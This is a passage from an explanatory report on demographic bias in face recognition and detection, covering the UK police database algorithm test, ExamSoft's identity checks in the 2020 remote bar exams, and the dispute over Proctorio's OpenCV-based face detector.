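Lower is better in both of the last columns, so A is fairer by the Gini coefficient and B is fairer by the ratio. A scores worse on the ratio because it serves one group unusually well: its very low rate for group 1 pulls the geometric mean down to 32. B's worst-served group has 160 false matches per million and A's has 100, so anyone mainly concerned about the people with the most errors would choose A. The ratio also can't be calculated if any group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then zero.

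Disagreements of this kind have become a practical problem for companies that certify face recognition. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, describes research in which the testing company Fime and academic partners concluded that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* compares 19 measures and advises choosing one according to the type of bias at issue. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), a separate study, tests several measures on the same face recognition models, calls fairness evaluation "inherently unstable" under current practices, and proposes an index of how much the measures disagree.

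Adding an index of disagreement to 19 measures seems unlikely to help a university administrator. Each group's error rates would be more useful, since anyone can calculate any of these measures from them.

### The British police search

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, tested the algorithm that police across the United Kingdom use to search the Police National Database. The German company Cognitec makes the algorithm, which police use after an incident to compare a face from, say, CCTV or a doorbell camera with about 19 million custody photos. Police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published with the full test results on 4 December 2025.

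The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. The volunteers reported their own ethnicity and sex. Some photos imitated custody pictures, while others were selfies or were taken with phones and digital cameras, indoors and outdoors. The test database held about 180,000 real custody photos, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. ("Asian" here mainly means South Asian.) The person searched for was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

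With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns candidates, all of them wrong, when the right person is absent. The next table shows how often a search for an absent person returned at least one candidate above the threshold. The last row gives the share of searches that found the right person when they were present.

| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
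|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Everyone: false positives | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
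| Everyone: right person found | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, nearly one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a false candidate. The rate was 5.5% for Black people as a whole and 0.04% for white people. The 5.5% average obscures the difference between Black women and Black men, much as Microsoft's average did in Gender Shades.

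News reports focused on the comparison between Black and white women at 0.80, where Black women's false positive rate was almost 100 times as high. That ratio is unreliable because the white women's rate of 0.1% has a standard error of 0.1 points, as one would expect if a single volunteer's photos caused all the false positives. One more such volunteer, or one fewer, would change the ratio greatly. The evidence of a gap is still strong, because Black women's rate was 12 times as high at 0.75, where white women also had a fair number of false positives.

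As in the hypothetical exam example, the ratio and the difference can move in opposite directions. When the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio of Black women's rate to white women's falls from about 100 to about 5, but the difference grows from 10 percentage points to 57. The smaller ratio doesn't make the lower threshold fairer to Black women, for whom 72% of searches go wrong at that setting. At 0.80, the worst-group ratio that NIST uses can't be calculated from this table because the rate for white men is zero.

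A threshold of 0.90 removed every false positive, but the algorithm then found only 86.9% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 91.3% of white volunteers and 97.9% of Asian volunteers. For Black men the figure was 83.0%. The looser thresholds wrongly matched a different group most often. Police might mind missing some suspects less than accusing innocent people, but an identity check with the 0.90 threshold would wrongly reject Black men more often than anyone else.

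A false positive usually puts at risk someone whose custody photo is in the database, since the software proposes them as the suspect. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the searched photo. NPL calculated which groups the false candidates would come from if the searched photos had the same ethnic mix as people arrested, and argued that this mix can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias. The algorithm still has a large effect in NPL's figures. At 0.70, Black people would make up about 10% of the searched photos but 25% of the false top candidates, while white people would make up 82% of the photos and 43% of the false top candidates.

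The test probably made the algorithm look better than it is in use. The volunteers' faces were in focus and filled much of the picture, unlike most faces on CCTV. The police database is also about 100 times the size of the test database, so by NIST's formula the same threshold should give more false positives. The ethnic mix of the police database is different, so the gaps between groups could be larger or smaller in practice.

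### Why police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". Internal documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%.

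Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the NPCC, said that the decision to return to the lower threshold was "not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm, according to DESIblitz. Her argument has some merit, because blurred CCTV pictures give lower similarity scores than NPL's portraits, so a stricter threshold would have made the police miss more genuine matches than the test suggests. But the drop from 56% to 14% counts both correct and incorrect possible matches. Without knowing how many of the lost matches were correct, nobody can tell how much useful police work the higher threshold prevented.

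The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police now use. The Home Office's summary suggests that it is about 0.80 or below. According to the summary, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's operational setting, and in NPL's results that happens only in this range. The differences between groups are substantial at those thresholds, though the summary describes them as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

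The government's main defence is human review. A trained operator looks at every candidate, an investigating officer checks again, and police must treat a match as intelligence and seek other evidence before acting. NPL didn't test how well the reviewers check matches. Wilding and Boffey report that by November 2025 forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match.

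Ministers had known of the bias since October 2024, according to an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, heard of it only in the week before publication. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, concluded that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place".

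The Home Office had by then bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. It said that police could use the new algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation, and planned an operational trial for early 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on one. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Users also searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several people. These findings considerably weaken the government's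 defence, since human review can correct the algorithm's errors only if reviewers know they are supposed to correct them.

A week earlier, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had promised new laws on police face recognition and an independent watchdog. Live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by, has also raised concerns about bias. Essex Police paused its use after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

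### What carries over to exams

A student's identity check is one-to-one, so NIST's verification results are the closest guide. Honest students are harmed by false non-matches, in which the software fails to match them to their own photo. The gaps in false non-matches are therefore more relevant to students than the much larger ratios NIST reports for false matches, which do not harm honest students.

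Students' webcam pictures are probably more like NIST's border photos than its mugshots. They come from cheap cameras in bedrooms and kitchens, often with a window or lamp behind the student and nobody to adjust the lighting. NIST would expect more false non-matches for people with dark skin in these conditions. The size of the gap would depend on the algorithm, the threshold and the camera, and universities may not know the first two. Burgess and colleagues had to reverse-engineer ExamSoft's program to find out which matcher it used in bar exams.

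Grother said in NIST's 2019 announcement that a false non-match may be only an inconvenience, such as when a phone unlocks on the second try. The error is more serious for a student about to start an exam, whose failed check goes on record for an administrator.

None of these results gives a rate of missed detections. NPL counted a photo that the algorithm could not process as a search that returned nobody, so the results don't distinguish faces the software failed to find from faces it failed to match. In the searches for people who were in the database, the algorithm could not process one photo, a Black man's selfie. Another 28 searches gave odd results, some because the software couldn't find the eyes, and the testers were able to mark the eyes by hand and run those searches again. Proctoring software has to keep finding a face in live video throughout an exam, with nobody to mark the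 eyes by hand.

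## ExamSoft and the remote bar exams of 2020

In most US states, people must pass the bar exam to get a licence to practise law. In October 2020, because of the pandemic, law graduates in 20 states took the exam remotely in front of their webcams. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which supplies exam questions to the states, expected more than 30,000 candidates, according to VentureBeat (2020). The NCBE required states that held the exam remotely to use ExamSoft's platform and to obtain an image of each candidate at login, according to the ABA Journal's *California gets demand letter to stop using facial recognition technology* (2021).

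California required ExamID, which compares a candidate's face with a baseline photo, and ExamMonitor, which records the session. The State Bar of California's *October 2020 Bar Exam FAQs* (2020) told candidates that they would set the baseline photo in a compulsory mock exam. The real exam had eight sessions over two days, and candidates had to verify their identity during a ten-minute log-on period before each one. Anyone who missed that period because their internet connection failed could not finish the exam.

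### Candidates whose faces ExamSoft could not identify

When Areeb Khan, a law student in New York, tried to start a practice exam, he got the message "Due to poor lighting we are unable to identify your face." He added more light and then tried the bathroom, the brightest room in his apartment, but neither helped. He began to suspect that the problem was his dark skin. He could sign in only after days of exchanges with customer service, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition*.

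Others had similar trouble. Ahmed Alamri, an Arab American candidate in California, estimated that he tried to pass the mock exam's identity check as many as 75 times, in different rooms and under different lights. Each time the software reported a problem with the lighting, according to Vice's *Students are rebelling against eye tracking exam surveillance tools*. In *Has Virtual Proctoring Gone Too Far?*, Harwood reports that Sergine Beaubrun took her mock exam standing on a table with her laptop, her face right next to the ceiling light.

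Kiana Caton, a Black candidate in California, had no trouble in the mock exam but still planned to keep a light shining on her face throughout the two-day exam. She had learned the tactic from other dark-skinned graduates, and the light sometimes gave her a headache. These accounts can't show how often the software failed, but Caton's shows that its reputation alone could make the exam harder.

It isn't clear which step in ExamID failed. News reports mostly describe failed identification, but the software has to find a usable face before it can compare that face with a baseline photo. In California's mock exam, candidates were still setting their baseline photos, so the software may have had nothing to compare Alamri's face with. A message about poor lighting would fit a missed detection or a failed image-quality check at least as well as a false non-match.

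The State Bar said that a failed identity check would not stop anyone from taking the exam. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2020) replied in a letter to the California Supreme Court that failed checks would still bring candidates of color extra scrutiny from human reviewers. Donna Hershkowitz, the State Bar's interim executive director, had promised that four people would analyse any face recognition problem, and believed that this and other steps would eliminate bias. Four reviewers may well catch the software's mistakes, but the ACLU objected partly to the review itself, which some groups would face more often than others even if every reviewer were fair.

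### Teninbaum's workaround and ExamSoft's answer

Gabe Teninbaum, a professor at Suffolk University Law School, tried to reproduce the "poor lighting" message and could not. He has light skin, so his result fits what the candidates suspected, though one person's test is weak evidence. The Verge's *ExamSoft’s proctoring software has a face-detection problem* describes a workaround he then proposed in a report. A school would give every student the same generic picture as a baseline and ask ExamSoft to turn on "deferred identification", which lets students start the exam after a failed check. ExamID would then fail everyone, and the school would check the students' selfies by hand.

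The workaround treats students equally by making the automated check useless. Teninbaum wanted schools to be able to bypass ExamID until the technology stopped discriminating. His proposal works better for a law school, where teachers know their students, than for a state exam with thousands of strangers.

ExamSoft told The Verge that deferred identification was now the default, and that students could choose their own baseline picture and test it before an exam. The company gave a fuller answer in a letter to six US senators, which the legal news site Above the Law quotes at length. ExamSoft wrote that it had looked for systemic problems linked to race or gender and had "found none". It said the usual causes of trouble were internet connections, poor picture quality and lighting.

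According to the same letter, ExamSoft kept no statistics on users' inquiries about the accuracy of its face recognition. This makes its finding hard to credit, because detecting a disparity requires comparing failure rates between groups. A company that investigates complaints one by one could trace each to a dim room and still miss that dim rooms cause more failures for people with dark skin. NIST's work on photo quality showed that underexposure loses detail in dark skin, so lighting and skin tone can both contribute to the same failure.

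### What happened to California's 3,190 flags

In California, 8,920 people took the October exam online, and 3,190 of them, nearly 36%, had their videos flagged for review. A State Bar manager gave these figures at a meeting in December, according to the ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*.

Accounts of the review differ. The State Bar's FAQ said that artificial intelligence would check each recording and that two rounds of human proctors would then screen the events it flagged. In Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021), ExamSoft's chief executive, Sebastian Vos, said that human reviewers worked "blindly", without knowing what the software had found. A reviewer who starts from the software's list may defer to it, so blind review would be a better safeguard. News reports attribute the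 3,190 flags to the software alone. But if ExamSoft's human reviewers had already checked them, as EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) pointed out, they had kept a great many that the State Bar later dismissed.

State Bar staff reviewed the flagged videos and sent 432 candidates (429 according to Bloomberg Tax) a "Chapter 6 notice", which says the candidate may have broken the exam rules and invites a reply. Managers then reviewed those candidates' videos for "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation. By 8 January 2021 they had affirmed 47 notices and had six left to decide, according to the ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*.

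| Stage | Candidates | Share of online candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% |
| Flagged | 3,190 | 35.8% |
| Received a notice | 432 | 4.8% |
| Notice affirmed by 8 January | 47 | 0.5% |

The State Bar cleared about 98% of the people flagged. Only about one in 20 candidates received a notice, although Above the Law wrote that California had told a third of all candidates to prove they weren't cheating.

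The 47 affirmed cases included leaving the camera's view and having an electronic device, food or drink in the exam area, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021), so not all of them were cheating. But "clear and convincing" is a demanding standard, so some of the people the State Bar cleared may have broken a rule. The rules were strict enough to catch many innocent people. Candidates could not have a glass of water in the room, and the State Bar's FAQ listed failing to keep the webcam centred on one's face as a common reason for a notice.

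Some candidates received notices that their eyes had been out of view for a prolonged period or that the recording had no audible sound. Candidates had ten days to respond. The FAQ had promised that they could request a copy of the flagged video, but according to EFF, they did not have access to it when the notices went out. Penalties could range from a warning to a score of zero for the whole exam, and a violation could also count against a candidate in the State Bar's assessment of their character.

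Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of the candidates, believed the State Bar had sent the notices without anyone watching the videos first. The State Bar said its staff had reviewed them. Managers withdrew 379 of the 432 notices, or 88%, so any initial review can't have been very thorough.

Other states used the same software with very different results. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote candidates, about 0.3%, and Texas sent fewer than 20 notices among its 1,116 candidates. ExamSoft said it leaves each state to decide what counts as a violation. That plausibly explains much of the difference, since California's candidates were probably not that much more likely to break the rules. Neither New York nor ExamSoft would tell Bloomberg Tax how many of the state's candidates the software had initially flagged, so nobody can compare the flags themselves.

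### No public breakdown by race

No breakdown of California's flags by race appears to be public, so the evidence is limited to individual cases. One of Joyce's clients, a Hispanic man, received a notice because the software had marked him "not present" during sessions he had completed. The State Bar later cleared him. ExamSoft said it needed more information, but that the case seemed "highly irregular" because people review each file. *COVID Bar Exams and Resistance to States’ Continued Use of Facial Recognition* (Brewster, 2021) describes Ian To, a graduate of Asian descent whose exam was flagged because the software could not verify his identity before and during the exam.

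In February 2021 the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law threatened to sue on To's behalf. The State Bar replied that the group had discussed face recognition "in only the most general terms" and had not shown how its limited use in the exam harmed women or people of color. The criticism was reasonable, since the group's letter relied on studies of other software, but outsiders did not have the State Bar's data on flags.

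The Lawyers' Committee put off its lawsuit while it waited for data from the State Bar, including pass rates by race, according to Bloomberg Tax. Pass rates would not have shown whether the software was biased, since a candidate could be falsely flagged and still pass. A useful breakdown would give the share of each racial group that the software flagged, the reasons for the flags, and the share that the State Bar later cleared.

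Without those figures, the 36% is good evidence that the system flagged far too many people, but not that it was racially biased. Some of the notices were about sound, which has nothing to do with skin tone, and the system could have flagged every racial group at the same rate.

### The face matcher inside Examplify

ExamSoft declined to tell VentureBeat which company had created its face recognition technology. Burgess and colleagues examined Examplify, ExamSoft's exam software, and found that it used face-api.js, a face-matching program that anyone can download, with the pretrained models its developer had released publicly, so they could test the same matcher themselves.

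The researchers used four collections of research photos. MORPH-II contains government photos of people in custody, and Multi-PIE contains photos that researchers took of volunteers in controlled conditions. LFWA+ and VGGFace2 contain photos taken in all sorts of conditions, and those in VGGFace2 came from image searches. The researchers used each person's earliest photo as the baseline. They compared it with later photos of the same person to measure false non-matches, and with photos of 50 other people to measure false matches.

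| Photo set | False non-match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II | 0.66% | 21% |
| Multi-PIE | 9.2% | 19% |
| VGGFace2 | 14% | 0.42% |
| LFWA+ | 22% | 0.69% |

The average false non-match rate in the study was 11.47%, the simple average of the four figures in the table. Burgess and colleagues considered rates this high unacceptable for an automated check, given the harm a failed check could do to a student. The average is not an estimate of the share of bar candidates who failed the check, because it depends on which photo sets the researchers chose. The range, from under 1% to 22%, is more informative.

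Wherever the matcher made few errors of one kind, it made many of the other. This is probably because custody photos have similar lighting, poses and backgrounds, which make any two photos look more alike, whether they show the same person or different people. The matcher therefore accepts more pairs of both kinds. In everyday photos, lighting and pose vary more, which lowers all the similarity scores. Changing the photos therefore has much the same effect as moving the threshold.

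None of the four other programs that Burgess and colleagues tested, VGG-Face and ArcFace among them, kept both error rates low.

### Why the racial gap changed direction

The next table shows face-api.js's false non-match rates by race. The researchers left out Multi-PIE because it had too few people of some races. A dash means the photo set has no such label.

| Photo set | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic | Indian |
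|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | – |
| LFWA+ | 23% | 22% | 18% | – | 21% |
| VGGFace2 | 20% | 13% | 14% | – | 11% |

On VGGFace2, the matcher wrongly rejected Black people about 1.5 times as often as white people, a difference of 7 percentage points. On MORPH-II, it wrongly rejected white people about 1.9 times as often as Black people, but the difference was only half a percentage point. The difference in percentage points is the better guide because it shows how many more people would fail the check.

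The study describes the rates for Black people as significantly higher on both LFWA+ and VGGFace2, but for face-api.js, only the VGGFace2 gap is substantial. LFWA+ provided about 7,400 same-person comparisons across all races, while VGGFace2 provided 457,000. A gap of one percentage point in the smaller set could easily be due to chance.

Two of the other programs, Facenet and ArcFace, showed the same reversal, rejecting white people more often on MORPH-II and Black people more often on VGGFace2. The photos therefore probably caused it, rather than something peculiar to face-api.js. Lighting is a likely reason, since NIST's results for well-lit mugshots and poorer border photos differed in a similar way.

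Burgess and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. The photo sets differ in other ways, such as who is in them and who assigned the race labels.

A candidate's webcam picture is like a custody photo because the person faces the camera and holds still, but the lighting is more like that of an everyday snapshot. The real error rates may well have been between those for MORPH-II and VGGFace2, and a rough calculation suggests that they were well below VGGFace2's. With eight independent checks, an error rate of 20% per check would mean that 83% of Black candidates failed at least once, and a rate of 13% would mean that 67% of white candidates did. Fewer people would be affected if failures clustered, as they would when a candidate stays in the same room with the same camera, which is usually the case. Even so, many more white candidates would probably have complained if rates had been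 that high.

Burgess and colleagues argue that a gap in either direction would be harmful. If software flagged minority candidates much less often than others, they write, opponents of affirmative action could use the gap to question those candidates' competence. This harm is more speculative than the harm of failing an identity check just before an exam.

### Turned heads and uneven light

The researchers imitated the repeat comparisons that Examplify can make during an exam by using Multi-PIE pictures of the same people at different angles and in different light.

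Face-api.js wrongly rejected fewer than 6% of same-person pairs when the head was turned up to 45 degrees to either side, and fewer than 10% at 60 degrees, where the other four programs rejected between 41% and 85%. At 75 degrees it rejected 32% in one direction and 42% in the other, and at 90 degrees, a full profile, about 80%. People rarely turn that far while reading a screen, so ordinary head movements would cause few failures with this matcher.

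Lighting had a less predictable effect. The researchers compared a well-lit baseline with pictures in four other lighting conditions. Under one of the two most extreme conditions, face-api.js wrongly rejected 17% of same-person pairs, but only 2.9% when the same light came from the opposite side. The researchers do not explain the difference. They note that lighting can change in this way during real exams, which may start in daylight and end after dark.

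The researchers did not report the results of these tests by race, for the same reason they left Multi-PIE out of the main comparison. The study therefore can't show whether Khan and Alamri were right to suspect that poor lighting caused more failures for people with dark skin. The researchers also acknowledge that race labels are only a rough guide to skin tone.

The false non-match rates may also include some detection failures, because the researchers say the rate rises when a program can't find facial features. All the tests ran software from 2020 to 2022 on research photos, not webcam pictures of bar candidates.

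Burgess and colleagues recommended that schools and examiners avoid face recognition where possible and, when they do use it, have several reviewers from diverse backgrounds check the results. They also said ExamID could keep students from taking an exam, but this is true only where deferred identification is turned off.

### How ExamSoft and the bar exam have changed

California and New York planned no major fixes for the next remote exam, in February 2021, but California promised a more realistic mock exam and clearer notices. JD Journal reported that nearly 31% of California's remote candidates had technical problems in July 2021, and that ExamSoft attributed them to how much memory video proctoring used. The NCBE ended the online option starting in February 2022, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which hoped that the change would also end the use of face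 recognition in bar exams.

ExamSoft has kept ExamID, but deferred identification has made its failures less disruptive. Administrators can also turn the check off for individual students, according to ExamSoft's *Exam ID* (2023). ExamSoft does not name the face-matching algorithm in its current specification, so it is unclear whether the error rates that Burgess and colleagues measured still apply.

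California tried remote testing again in February 2025, letting candidates choose between remote and in-person exams. It hired ProctorU, which trades as Meazure Learning and had reviewed exam recordings for ExamSoft. Candidates had widespread problems, and the State Bar sued Meazure Learning in May. In a 2026 settlement, the company agreed to pay $5.25 million and waive an unpaid invoice of $1.36 million, according to the State Bar of California.

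At the July 2026 exam, held at test centres, candidates typed their essays in Examplify on their own laptops and answered the multiple-choice questions on paper, according to the State Bar of California's *Bar Exam Countdown* (2026). The State Bar's *February 2027 California Bar Exam* says that the next exam will also be entirely in person and that candidates must bring a physical photo ID to every session. Examplify will run without an internet connection, but ExamID needs one at the start of an exam.

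## The dispute over Proctorio's face detector

The dispute over Proctorio is about whether its software can find a face in the webcam picture, a step before the identity check at the centre of the ExamSoft complaints. In 2021 a student, Lucy Satheesan, tested the face detection models she found in Proctorio's browser extension, and they missed more than half of the Black faces, according to Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*. Proctorio has since answered that she used unsuitable pictures and the wrong models, and that outside auditors found no measurable bias in the company's own models.

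### How a Haar cascade finds a face

The models came from OpenCV, a free library of image-processing code. Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight*, a post about OpenCV updated in October 2023, says the company chose the library ten years earlier as the most lightweight way to use "Haar" features. Proctorio encrypts exam recordings end to end, so the face detection has to run on the student's own computer, where a light program is an advantage.

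A Haar cascade, which Paul Viola and Michael Jones introduced in 2001, works on a greyscale picture in which each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The program moves square windows of different sizes across the picture. In each window it compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, and each comparison is called a Haar feature. For example, the strip across a person's eyes is usually darker than the cheeks below it, and the bridge of the nose is usually brighter than the eyes on either side. During training, the developers' program goes through many pictures with and without faces and picks the features and thresholds that best separate the two.

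The features are grouped into stages. The program adds up the results of the first stage, which has only a few features, and rejects the window if the total is too low. Otherwise the window goes on to the next stage, which usually has more features. Only a window that passes every stage counts as a face. The method is fast because most windows contain wall or ceiling and fail an early stage.

The drawback is that a real face has to pass every stage too. If a cascade has 20 stages and each passes 99% of real faces, about 82% of faces get through all of them. If poor light lowers the pass rate to 95% per stage, only 36% do. (Real stages aren't independent, and a face gets several chances because the windows overlap, so this only illustrates how small losses add up.)

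### Why low contrast makes a real face fail

To account for varying lighting, Viola and Jones's program divides each brightness difference by the standard deviation of the brightness in the window. The table shows this calculation for an invented window of eight pixels. The upper row is wall, eye, eye, wall, and the lower row is wall, cheek, cheek, wall. The score is the average cheek brightness minus the average eye brightness, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the window needs a score of at least 1.5 to pass the first stage.

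| Picture | Upper row | Lower row | Cheeks minus eyes | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 110, 60, 60, 110 | 110, 120, 120, 110 | 60 | 23.5 | 2.6 |
| Dim light, perfect camera | 11, 6, 6, 11 | 11, 12, 12, 11 | 6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Dim light, real camera | 14, 9, 5, 8 | 11, 12, 10, 15 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Bright window behind | 240, 18, 18, 240 | 240, 36, 36, 240 | 18 | 106.7 | 0.2 |

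Dim light alone doesn't lower the score here, because the eye-cheek difference and the standard deviation shrink in proportion. But real cameras add random noise. In the third row, the noise changes each pixel by at most four levels, which is enough to make the face fail the test. In good light, the same noise would lower the score only from 2.6 to 2.5. In the last row, the face is a silhouette, and the bright background makes the standard deviation so large that the eye-cheek difference is small by comparison.

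Dark skin reflects less light, so under the same lighting the difference in brightness between the cheeks and the eyes is often smaller, and image noise can more easily hide it. More light on the face helps. Motherboard reported that one student complained on Twitter of having to "collect all the light God has to offer".

Newer detectors use neural networks, which learn their own features from many example pictures instead of only comparing rectangles. They can still fail when a picture has lost too much detail. Klum and Smetters do not say what type of detector Respondus Monitor uses, but their 2022 test shows how much a vendor's detection can improve. No skin tone had a higher error rate than all the others in normally lit videos, but people with the darkest skin had significantly more errors in dark videos.

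In 2025 they ran Respondus's newer models on the same videos, and the errors fell from 92 to 18, or 0.04% of videos. Only 12 remained after they controlled for poor lighting. They wrote that fairness had become "a footnote rather than a headline", but acknowledged that there were now too few errors to compare groups. With an average of three errors for each of the six skin types, a couple of videos could decide which group looks worst. Respondus had also planned in 2022 to add these videos to its routine tests of new algorithms. Its developers may therefore have fixed failures on these videos, and the improvement could be smaller on videos they had never seen.

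### Satheesan's test

Satheesan attended a school that used Proctorio. She told Motherboard she started investigating because the company claimed to know of "fewer than five" cases in which race had caused problems, which she thought unlikely given what students were reporting.

She looked through the code of Proctorio's Chrome extension and found that its face detection files had the same names as files published by OpenCV. Matching names are not proof, so she also showed Motherboard that the extension's models and OpenCV's models gave identical results on the same set of faces. A security researcher whom Motherboard consulted recreated her analysis.

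For the main test, she ran OpenCV's models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a public collection of Flickr photos with race labels. The Verge's *Students of color are getting flagged to their teachers because testing software* (2021) also describes the test.

| Label in FairFace | Images in which the models found no face |
|---|---|
| Black | 57% |
| Middle Eastern | 41% |
| White | 40% |
| East Asian | 37% |
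| Southeast Asian or Indian | 35% |
| Latinx | 33% |

The disparity between Black and white faces is 17 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.4. That is too large to be due to chance, because with about 1,500 images in each of FairFace's seven racial groups, the standard error of the difference would be less than 2 points.

Skin tone doesn't fully explain the pattern either. The models missed more white faces than Southeast Asian or Indian ones, although many Southeast Asian and Indian people have darker skin. The groups' photos may differ in pose, lighting or quality, which could also account for some of the gap between Black and white faces. Satheesan had one counterexample, a photo of two women side by side in nearly the same pose, in which the models found the white woman's face and missed the Black woman's. Differences between photos can't explain that result, but it is a single picture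 that she chose.

A 57% failure rate doesn't mean that most Black students were locked out of their exams, because students can try again. Proctorio opens a support chat after three failed attempts. If each attempt were independent, 19% of Black students and 6% of white students would fail all three. But the same students would probably fail repeatedly, as with the repeated checks in the bar exam, so the actual percentages would be higher.

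### Were the pictures unsuitable?

In Proctorio's initial response, its spokesperson, Meredith Shadle, sent Motherboard a link to the company's licences page, which lists OpenCV, and welcomed the confirmation that Proctorio uses face detection, not facial recognition. The company did not answer when Motherboard asked whether it had adapted OpenCV's models.

The company explained its objections to the pictures in a later post, also called *Setting the Record Straight*. It points out that FairFace includes children, cartoons, photos of photos, pictures with replaced backgrounds, partial side views and people deliberately hiding their faces. None of the pictures came from a webcam.

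This is a good reason not to treat Satheesan's percentages as failure rates in exams. A model trained on faces seen from the front will often miss a side view, and students mostly face their screens. But it doesn't explain why the models missed Black faces more often. Unusable pictures raise the failure rate for every group and create a gap only if they are more common in one group than in another.

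Unusable pictures can even make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that 30% of the pictures in each group were unusable and the models failed on all of them. Without those pictures, the failure rate would be 39% for Black faces and 14% for white faces. The difference would grow from 17 to 24 points and the ratio from 1.4 to 2.7. If 30% of the pictures of white faces were unusable, about 50% of those of Black faces would have to be unusable to explain the whole gap. Proctorio has not shown such an imbalance, though the collection is public and anyone could look for one.

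The lack of webcam pictures could make the results overstate or understate how often the detector misses faces in exams. Webcam pictures show people from the front and close up, which makes detection easier, but they are often poorly lit, which makes it harder, particularly for dark skin.

### Were they the wrong models?

In its post about OpenCV, Proctorio says it ships OpenCV's default models alongside its own and compares the two to measure its progress. It concedes that the default models "might have bias in them" and says it trained its own on webcam images divided into equal groups by perceived gender, skin tone and age.

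If this was already true in 2021, Satheesan's results are about models that Proctorio didn't rely on. Her comparison doesn't rule this out, because OpenCV's files would give the same results whether or not Proctorio used them in exams. To show that Proctorio relied on them, she would have had to feed pictures to the running detector. Motherboard's description of models "embedded in Proctorio's tool" is consistent with her having tested either the files alone or the running detector.

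But Proctorio didn't clear this up in 2021, when Motherboard asked whether it had adapted the models. Proctorio announced in August 2021 that it had introduced a new face detector that spring, around the time Satheesan published her findings. Even if she tested an outdated version, it might have been the one students used during the first year of the pandemic.

Proctorio adds that people who claim to have found its models in certain compressed files have either outdated models or decoy "honeytrap" files, which it has since removed from the extension. If researchers did test decoys, Proctorio is right that their results don't measure its detector, but Proctorio put the decoys there. Outsiders then can't identify the real model without the company's help.

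Training on balanced groups of webcam pictures would probably narrow the gap, but it does not guarantee equal error rates. According to the same post, Proctorio uses OpenCV only for Haar features and for Canny edge detection, which marks places where brightness changes sharply. Both depend on contrast, so a better-trained model of this kind could still have trouble with a dark face in a dim room. Proctorio has published no error rates for its own models that would show the size of this problem.

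### The audits

Before Motherboard's article appeared, six US senators asked Proctorio how it ensured its software was accurate for students of every skin tone. Proctorio (2021) replied in January 2021 that it had "not verified a single instance" in which skin tone made monitoring less accurate. It added that millions of people had used the software in countries such as India, Nigeria and Kenya, and it doubted it could have succeeded there if the product had race-based defects.

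That argument is weak because the software's buyers are universities and other institutions, not the students who struggle with it. Support agents could also override the detector, after an average wait of about 12 seconds in 2020, so Proctorio would not necessarily have lost a customer when detection failed. The number of overrides in each country would have been much better evidence.

According to the letter, Proctorio had also hired BABL AI, a consultancy that audits algorithms, in September 2020 to advise on the new detector and then audit the finished version. When Proctorio announced the detector, it quoted BABL AI as having "found no measurable (statistically significant) bias".

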